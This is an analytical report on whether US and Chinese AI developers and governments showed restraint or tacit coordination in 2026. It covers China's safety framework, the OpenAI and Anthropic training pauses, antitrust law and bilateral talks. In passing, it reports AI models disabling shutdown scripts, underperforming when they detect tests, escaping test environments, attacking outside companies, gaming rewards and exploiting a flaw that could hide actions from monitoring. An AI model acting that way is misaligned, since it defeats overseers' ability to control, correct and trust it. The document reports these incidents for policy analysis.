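On 14 September 2026, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published a much broader account of the dangers. Research institutes and companies helped write it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which models help to improve themselves or their successors. It wants people to watch whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed their ability to foresee and control it. The framework also warns that models may deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or take system permissions that nobody gave them. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately underperformed when they recognised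 a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, had already found growing worry about loss of control and the abuse of open models in the previous version. Chinese official guidance therefore covers many of the risks that worry American researchers.

The committee calls promoting innovation the first priority and does not conclude that development should slow down. It wants regulators to allow new technology room for mistakes in controlled trials, but to act promptly against threats, including those to human survival. It also lists other countries' export controls among the safety risks of AI, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. The Korean outlet OhmyNews notes that the Chinese list of risks is much wider than the American one and includes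 ideological security and cultural diversity.

TC260's framework is guidance. Zhao explains that the committee asks developers to check safety during training, but the framework gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to see the training. The law firm Haynes Boone also described the 2024 version as non-binding in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. A company that ignored the advice on self-improving models would break the law only if it also broke a binding rule.

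Guidance can later lead to rules. According to OhmyNews, the framework informs national standards, which then shape industry rules and company practice. China has begun drafting a mandatory standard on the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. In May 2026, three government bodies had already issued a policy that requires developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. These measures concern how agents behave, so a developer could meet them while improving its models as fast as possible.

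China also has less visible machinery for testing frontier models than the United States or Britain. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes mainly represented the country abroad. It did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently at home.

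### Have the rules slowed frontier development?

By 31 October 2026, developers had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 applications or features, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). They completed 133 of those filings in September and October, a higher monthly rate than the earlier average. At that rate, all 1,245 would have taken about 19 months, whereas the Interim Measures have been in force for more than three years.

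These figures show that the process isn't blocking AI services in general, but they are poor evidence of its effect on frontier models. The regulator's figures cover completed filings but not how long companies waited. Many of the services are also far from the frontier. Mercedes-Benz and Volvo, for example, have filed in-car assistants that use ByteDance models.

Like a short American review, a wait before launch would do little to slow AI development, because the developer could train its next model in the meantime.

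Chinese companies still release models often. In November 2026 Alibaba released Qwen4-Max and Zhipu released GLM-5.4, according to Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026). Zhipu postponed other releases that month, reportedly for lack of chips. A better test of the rules would compare the dates on which each leading developer finished, filed and released a model. The rules may have delayed particular launches, but without those dates there is little reason to think that they have slowed the development of frontier models.

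Beijing has also been easing some rules for industry. In late November the National Data Administration proposed 12 measures to help companies use data for training, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet. Under the draft, an AI company could reduce or escape liability for harmful output by showing that it had followed the law and taken reasonable precautions, but would remain liable if it had not taken precautions.

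A broad AI law could change this, but China still has none. The government has been working on one since 2023 and confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up that work.

### What the state can do without a law

The Chinese state has many ways to influence developers besides published rules, including limiting their access to chips. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports of the chip to favour domestic chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. American export controls therefore explain only part of China's chip shortage.

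Chinese developers are probably training with less computing power than they could have bought, which is a kind of restraint. But Beijing is accepting slower progress because it wants Chinese chipmakers to have customers, so that the country depends less on American suppliers and is harder to hold back later. It would want that whether or not American developers slowed down.

The state also steers companies towards particular uses of AI. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said practical applications should drive innovation under the current five-year plan, and gave priority to mining, work at height and disaster relief. Six days later the industry ministry and five other bodies named 34 leading "smart" factories, which together had developed more than 1,000 industrial AI agents. Such policies help companies that find practical uses for their models but do not penalise companies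 for training larger ones.

Voluntary pledges are harder to interpret. In November the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched a code of conduct for AI agents with Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and others. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) reports that the 20 organisations promised to monitor agents and shut them off if they behaved abnormally. The same institute had led a wider set of safety commitments in 2025 and planned to follow them with disclosure and testing, according to ITHome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). A company may find it hard to refuse an institute with ties to its regulators. Even so, the new code covers how agents operate and does not limit training, much like the White House accord of September.

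The Chinese state and Chinese companies are less closely tied than the players of *Intelligence Rising* imagined. In a 2025 article in The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke pointed to an April 2025 law promising private companies stronger rights, and saw signs that the state was relaxing its control. China's leading developers also need investors. Zhipu and MiniMax are publicly listed, and Zhao notes that this gives them reason to release products quickly when funding depends on growth.

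Informal government influence makes China's conduct harder for outsiders to interpret. If officials privately asked a company to postpone a training run, American observers might see only the delay and attribute it to a technical problem or a shortage of money. Even if they learned of the request, they would still have to find out whether officials had made it because American companies were holding back.

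### What China is racing towards

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that China is not racing towards AGI. They wrote that most of the government's influential advisers doubted AGI was close, and that the top leaders had not made it a national goal. They saw no sign of a state effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

Brookings describes three other races that Chinese developers are running instead:

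- In efficiency, they try to get more from limited chips. One method, quantisation, stores a model's numbers less precisely, which can halve the memory that Alibaba's Qwen models need.
- In adoption, they give models away and earn money from services built around them.
- In physical products, they put AI into cars, phones, delivery vehicles and robots.

Brookings names DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's Eddie Wu as exceptions to the general lack of interest in AGI. Wu's roadmap to superintelligence came with a large investment. Neither man speaks for the government, but their companies build several of China's best models.

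More recent evidence also suggests that Chinese researchers are aiming for the frontier of AI. In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere published a five-stage plan for recursive self-improvement, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. In the first stage, a model carries out improvements that engineers have designed. In the last, the model keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. The researchers gave no timetable and called for strict safeguards.

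Zhipu has committed money, which is stronger evidence of intent than a research plan. It said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising, or up to $3 billion, on its next generation of models and a "fully self-training system".

Efficiency is weak evidence for either side of this debate, because the chip shortage forces companies to be efficient whatever they want to build. The way Chinese developers used a large new supply of computing power would be better evidence. If they spent most of it on serving customers, that would strengthen the case that they care mainly about adoption.

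The Chinese government emphasises adoption and industrial uses of AI in its plans and public statements, and there is little evidence of a state-led race to AGI. But some leading Chinese companies say openly that they want to build AGI or superintelligence, and the state has not stopped them. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's description may have become less accurate since 2025, at least for the companies.

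### Why different aims are not tacit coordination

If Beijing funds factory robots because it expects them to do more for economic growth than a larger language model would, it is pursuing its own top priority, not giving up a faster AGI programme in return for American restraint. If American developers then sped up, they would not be breaking a tacit understanding, so Beijing would have no breach to respond to.

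If Beijing changed course, it could be hard to tell whether it had been coordinating with the United States until then. For example, an American company might build a system that convinced Chinese leaders that AGI was both near and decisive, and they might respond with a national project of their own. That could mean that China had been holding back on condition that the United States did too, but it could also mean only that its leaders had changed their minds about what the technology could do. Showing that China had been coordinating would require evidence that it had earlier considered such a project, could have afforded it, and had set it aside because it expected American restraint.

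China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, reacted defensively to American progress in a September 2026 essay. According to Outlook India, he wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security. A single essay is weak evidence of what Beijing would do after a much larger American advance.

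### Beijing's response to calls for a slowdown

On 14 September 2026, Reuters asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about calls by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk for frontier developers to slow down. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that everyone should promote "open and inclusive development" and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*).

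The question Guo was answering mentioned Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Amodei's essay proposed a slower pace along with continued limits on chip sales to China. The state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Zhao reads Guo's reply as an objection to Amodei's description of China, not as a position on any particular way of slowing down.

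Bloomberg then asked the ministry to clarify. Guo's second answer, in the ministry's transcript for 15 September, was milder. He said that because AI was developing at "an incredible speed", it was all the more important to adjust regulation and strengthen safeguards promptly "to prevent it from getting out of control". He said China gave equal weight to development and security, and cited TC260's new framework as an example of its work. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), he also said that no country or company could solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should play the main role.

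Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace in these answers, and he did not say what China would do if American companies slowed down. His answers are consistent with a plan to match American restraint or a plan to use the time to catch up. A critic of the race might still not want a pause. *Beyond the AI Race*, by the Tsinghua University scholar Xiao Qian, for example, proposes separating cooperation on risks from competition over capabilities, which would leave both countries free to improve their models.

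The ministry's later statements were friendlier but no more specific about pace. On 26 September it said it respected the American term "superintelligence" and would look for common ground, according to CRI's *외교부 대변인, 인공지능 문제 관련 기자 질문에 답변* (2026). In November another spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI a common asset of humanity and urged countries not to form closed blocs, as UA.News reported in *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*.

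At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not curb progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reported their remarks in early December. Both men advise on or study policy but do not make it, so their views reflect expert opinion near the government rather than a statement of what Beijing will do.

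Gao did accept limits on systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals. A ban on such systems would be closer to Schelling's conspicuous line than a general promise to go slower. But the two governments would have to agree, without talking, on what counts as a system rewriting its own goals, and neither can easily see whether the other's companies are testing such a system.

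## Pauses by AI companies in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or postponed some of their most advanced work in the second half of 2026, although no law is known to have required this. Most of these pauses were short, and none stopped all of a company's work.

### What stopped and what continued

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. RL usually follows pretraining, when the model learns general patterns from a large amount of data. During RL, a model may run code and use other software, so a badly contained model can do harm long before its release.

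| Pause | What stopped | Length | Stated reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after a July incident | RL on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Its agents had attacked outside companies | Some other research, under new controls |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | It wanted stronger safeguards and more evidence of good behaviour | Smaller runs and evaluations |
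| OpenAI, 7 August | Work on its Astra model that did not meet new security rules | Varied | Astra might be capable of serious cyberattacks | Astra work that met the rules |
| Anthropic, after its own incidents | Cyber tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk RL | Several weeks for the RL | Its models had taken unauthorised actions during tests | Lower-risk RL |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet | Tests of its own defences |
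| OpenAI, late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | Training, from 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | It wanted better security and alignment | Sales of current models |

On 18 August, OpenAI published details of the two-week pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had restarted the large RL run but was still holding back some smaller experiments, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic had resumed most of its RL and all its cyber testing by 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but some of its high-risk training tasks were still waiting for review.

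The September pause ended on 1 October, after OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In a separate decision, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

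Anthropic's delay was still in force in early December. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety projects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

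The pauses were short relative to the American lead over China. At the best models' recent rate of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a two-week delay would set a company back about half a point and a six-week delay about 1.6 points, compared with an American lead of about 5 points in July. The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power its models use while monitored, whereas two weeks is only 4% of a year.

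### Why the companies stopped

Most of the pauses were responses to a company's own accident or test result. The Astra pause also followed OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches its "Critical" level of danger, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI acted even though it had concluded only that it could not rule out that level for Astra.

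Official pressure is harder to rule out. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it would delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But in June the government had forced Anthropic's newest models off the market and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. After that experience, OpenAI might well delay a model before the government asked it to.

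In July, OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident, rather than its restraint, prompted Anthropic to investigate, and Anthropic found that its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic probably paused its higher-risk RL before OpenAI described its own two-week pause, since Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and had mostly ended by 31 August.

Anthropic had also been slowing parts of its work for months. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its RL tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. A model that learns to cheat in training is a safety risk and a worse product, so the company had reason to take both steps whatever its competitors did.

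*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the November delay, by contrast, was not a response to any incident. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than 6–12 months. This shows that he measured the delay against the gaps between competitors, but the reasons he gave for it were security and alignment, not a matching delay elsewhere.

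OpenAI and Anthropic had financial reasons both to slow down and to keep going. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and another hacking incident could have damaged either sale. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two companies as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left. After Anthropic went public in November, UNN linked investor pressure to the company's decision to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei himself recommends waiting 60 to 90 days.

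### Applying the four tests

The pauses show unused capacity. OpenAI planned a large training run but did not start it, and Anthropic postponed a model it had planned to start in November. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the freed computing power went to other projects.

No known law or chip shortage explains the gap, so the pauses probably pass the second test too. However, a developer that has just found holes in its defences pauses partly because it cannot train safely until they are fixed, and not only because it is unwilling to train unsafely. The longer the repairs take, the more the pause resembles an ordinary engineering delay.

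The evidence is weakest on whether a rival's advance would have led either company to resume work. OpenAI restarted work as it met its own security requirements, and Anthropic's January date depends on its own progress. Neither company is known to have tied a restart to the other's actions.

The pauses were also hard to observe. OpenAI published the details of its summer pause four weeks after disclosing the breach, and Anthropic described its own pause after most of the training had resumed, so a rival that wanted to match either one would have learned the terms too late. Outside evaluators could make pauses easier to observe. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, reported in October on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.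 OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### Signs of conditional restraint

The companies' general statements about pausing are better evidence of conditional restraint. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's ability to control it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues in the policy, quoted by Axios, that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

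The policy contains two different conditions. The first, the lead requirement, depends on whether Anthropic is ahead of its rivals. The second depends on whether rivals also pause, and only this is tacit coordination, because it responds to their conduct. Anthropic's argument for the lead requirement is closer to the second condition, because it objects to pausing alone. Neither condition forbids a pause, so the November delay did not breach the policy even if Anthropic's lead was small.

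More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies eventually signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that shows the same reluctance to stop alone. They asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and their companies both endorsed the letter within hours. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that, according to the signatories, "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down by itself.

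OpenAI and Anthropic then did slow down on their own, but only for weeks, so the claim in the letter is best read as being about longer pauses. A company whose nearest rival is two or three months behind can pause for two weeks and stay ahead, but it can't pause for six months. For the same reason, the summer pauses are limited evidence of how either company would behave if safety required a much longer stop.

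Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. The dates make this doubtful for OpenAI, which had halted risky work immediately after the July incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

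On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", with three proposals: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needs to be paced and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, and xAI's Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

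Three days after the essay, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported. The delay is a case of restraint, but on Zuckerberg's view such restraint needs no coordination, because each company can decide for itself when a model is ready.

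When Altman publicly accepted Amodei's public commitment, the two companies were coordinating explicitly. Anyone can read what each promised and complain if either breaks its word. The coordination would have been tacit if OpenAI had admitted evaluators because it saw Anthropic do so, with no pledge from either. The White House accord that both companies signed later that month was also explicit.

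The matched pledge was also about inspection rather than speed, as Altman did not promise to delay a model if Anthropic did. Still, companies that can check each other's conduct through a trusted evaluator would find it easier to sustain restraint later, as in the repeated games. In October, Anthropic arranged for METR to evaluate its models and safety practices.

### What antitrust law allows

An agreement on speed would be legally riskier than one on inspection. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement automatically, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing each agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

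*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies this law to four ways of pausing that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out in 2023. In each, evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, and a failed test leads to a pause.

| Arrangement | Who decides on the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each company alone, under public pressure | Low |
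| Pausing agreement | The companies, by contract with one another | Considerable |
| Shared auditor | An auditor, whose finding against one company's model also binds the others | Uncertain |
| Legal requirement | The state | None |

The shared auditor is the difficult case under competition law. If Anthropic's model failed a test and OpenAI then had to stop work on one of its own models, one company's result would have reduced another's output. A court may see that as a cartel, although the companies would have a better defence if the auditor were independent and applied objective tests.

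American law is therefore more lenient on tacit coordination than on open agreement. Under the Supreme Court's *Twombly* decision, companies that merely hold back in parallel do not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. If Altman and Amodei each delayed a model because he expected the other to do so, they would probably be safe, whereas a signed promise to do the same could bring a lawsuit. But tacit restraint is harder for outsiders to verify and would be easier to abandon. Anthropic's August statement called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism", and the word "lawful" suggests that the company had the antitrust risk in mind.

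Felstead thinks most safety collaboration, such as testing each other's models or sharing reports of incidents, would survive a legal challenge. The difficulty is that companies may not want to find out in court. He proposes several remedies:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already guarantees joint research ventures the rule of reason and can spare them triple damages. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead would add a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.
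- Congress could exempt the sharing of information about frontier AI risks, as it did for cyber threats in 2015.
- The Justice Department and the FTC could replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and add a safe harbour for AI safety research.
- Companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains how it might respond to a particular plan.

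The last two would be quicker, but neither would stop a private company or customer from suing, and a new administration could reverse them. The proposed exception for pauses would be firmer but deliberately narrow. Felstead would limit it to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability, so it might cover a joint version of the August pauses but not a joint version of Anthropic's November delay, which was not a response to an incident.

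A law that required every developer to pause would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. This may be one reason the employees addressed their letter to the government and not to their employers.

### Did Chinese developers slow down too?

Chinese companies kept releasing models during the American pauses. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the month of the first incidents. DeepSeek released an experimental version of V4 Flash on 21 August, three days after OpenAI described its pause, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic's Opus 4.8* (2026). Xiaomi published its MiMo-V2.6 models in September, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and Zhipu's GLM-5.4 followed in November.

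These dates don't show whether anyone slowed down. A company trains a model weeks or months before releasing it, so the August and September releases mostly reflect decisions made before the American pauses became public. If a Chinese developer had stopped training for two weeks in late August, the pause might have slightly delayed a winter release or had no visible effect. American release dates are just as uninformative, since OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest RL run.

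Zhipu postponed releases in November because of a shortage of chips, according to reports that came out before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November. The postponement coincided with Anthropic's delay and is the nearest thing to a Chinese response, but its timing and reported cause suggest that it was not restraint in return.

A better test would use the dates when Chinese companies started and stopped their large training runs, but the companies do not routinely publish those dates. No Chinese developer is known to have announced a pause in response to an American pause.

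### Why this is not restraint between countries

Other American companies continued to advance frontier AI during the pauses. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). OpenAI's pause may have set the company back, but it gave Beijing little reason to think that the United States was slowing down.

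Even a pause by every American developer would not commit Chinese developers to stop. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea on 8 September, arguing that "the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). His objection rests on a prediction about China, and the think tank notes that it leaves open whether Chinese cooperation would change the government's mind. The company pauses did not test the prediction, because no company offered to stay paused if Moonshot or DeepSeek stopped as well.

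The Chinese government might also welcome American pauses without wanting to reciprocate. The Center for American Progress suspects that Chinese leaders fear an American company rushing out an uncontrollable model more than they fear their own developers, whom they believe they can manage. If so, an American pause reduces the danger that worries them more and gives Chinese companies time to catch up, whether or not those companies slow down.

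## Talks, signals and agreements between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to discuss the risks of AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of their published commitments limits how fast either country may develop AI.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, California, that government experts should meet to discuss advanced AI. They met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers from the choice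 of delegates that Washington wanted a specialised channel on AI safety, while Beijing saw the talks as part of a wider effort to steady relations.

The two governments published separate accounts of the talks. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion candid and constructive, and said the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) also called the discussion constructive but left out the American complaint. It said Beijing had objected to American "restrictions and repression" and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI.

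Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a gloomier account. They said the American delegation had arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials treated its worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

Biden and Xi had more success in Lima that November. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) recorded that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed prudence in developing military AI. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before. Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point about human control of nuclear weapons.

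The Lima statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, so either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or advise commanders. Neither leader gave up much by agreeing to it, since both would presumably want humans to make that decision whatever the other country did.

The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to the Asia Society. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Donald Trump's incoming team to keep the talks going, but that it had not seemed particularly interested.

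### Beijing, May 2026

Anthropic's Mythos model revived the idea of an emergency channel. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals about the model had led to quiet discussions before Trump's state visit to Beijing. The White House had not yet decided how formal a channel should be.

At the summit on 14 and 15 May, Trump and Xi agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke about it first and the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed it on 19 May. Their accounts do not conflict, but little was settled. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports only "constructive exchanges", the agreement to hold a dialogue, and a general wish to promote AI's development and improve its governance.

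The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported in July that officials expected to hold the first US-China AI talks of Trump's presidency shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September.

### Washington, September 2026

Before the Washington summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about AI risks. His examples were AI agents that escape control and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the news site Arab48.

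Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical texts, which both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promises another exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue" and promises one "in November 2026".

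The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI". The two governments probably mean the same thing, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The difference could matter if the usual definition of superintelligence applied, because there would then be no "SI incidents" to report through the channel yet.

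The channel's purpose is less clear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the White House did not explain which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it or what each side would have to tell the other. According to Arab48, the White House also did not name the agencies that would run the channel. The July attack by OpenAI's agents on outside companies looks like an obvious candidate for a warning, but an American official might hesitate to tell Beijing how the agents got out, because that could reveal how to attack OpenAI.

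Xi said publicly that both countries had a responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", as Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reported. Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* contrasted this with Washington's focus on speed, although Beijing stressed oversight without offering to slow down.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent described his hopes for the next meeting in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

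*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of a Pacific trade summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. His version goes further than the Lima statement because it covers conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones.

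The only evidence for the commitment is Bessent's word, since neither government included it in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency reported more vaguely that Xi told Trump they should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Endorsing that wording would not commit China to any particular limit on weapons.

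Some reports went further and said that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, a phrase from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) that does not match the reported words of Bessent, Trump or Xinhua. The nearest official wording is Trump's. He told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He did not say what the guardrails were, and the White House had not answered Frudd's request for details when the article appeared. "Minimum guardrails" is therefore at best a journalist's summary, not the text of an agreement.

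It is also unclear whether officials in Shenzhen exchanged any testing methods, as Bessent had hoped. Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As of early December, the summit had not taken place.

### Does any commitment limit pace?

| Subject | Commitment | Who has confirmed it | Effect on pace |
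|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | A direct channel between the governments (September 2026) | Both, in writing | None |
| Risks in general | A regular dialogue (May and September 2026) | Both, in writing | None |
| Testing practices | An expected exchange of methods (November 2026) | Bessent, before the summit | None unless tests became compulsory |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over the decision to use them (November 2024) | Both, in official summaries | None |
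| Other military action | Human involvement in major operations (November 2026) | Bessent, in an interview | None on development |
| Safety rules | "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" (November 2026) | Trump, in remarks to reporters | Unknown, since he gave no details |
| Pace of development | None | Nobody | None |

Both countries could keep every specific commitment in the table and still build more capable models as fast as their chips and money allowed. The military commitments restrict how armed forces use AI, and the incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong.

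Two of the subjects, testing and human control, could come to affect the pace of AI development. If the governments agreed on a test, and then on a score above which neither would allow a release, they would have a limit that each could recognise. "Human control" could also become a limit. Taken strictly, Xi's demand that people control AI's development would rule out a system that improves itself without supervision, which is close to the limit that Gao Wen, the Chinese government adviser, said he would accept. But neither government has explained the phrase that way, and a developer could claim to meet it by having an engineer approve whatever the system proposed.

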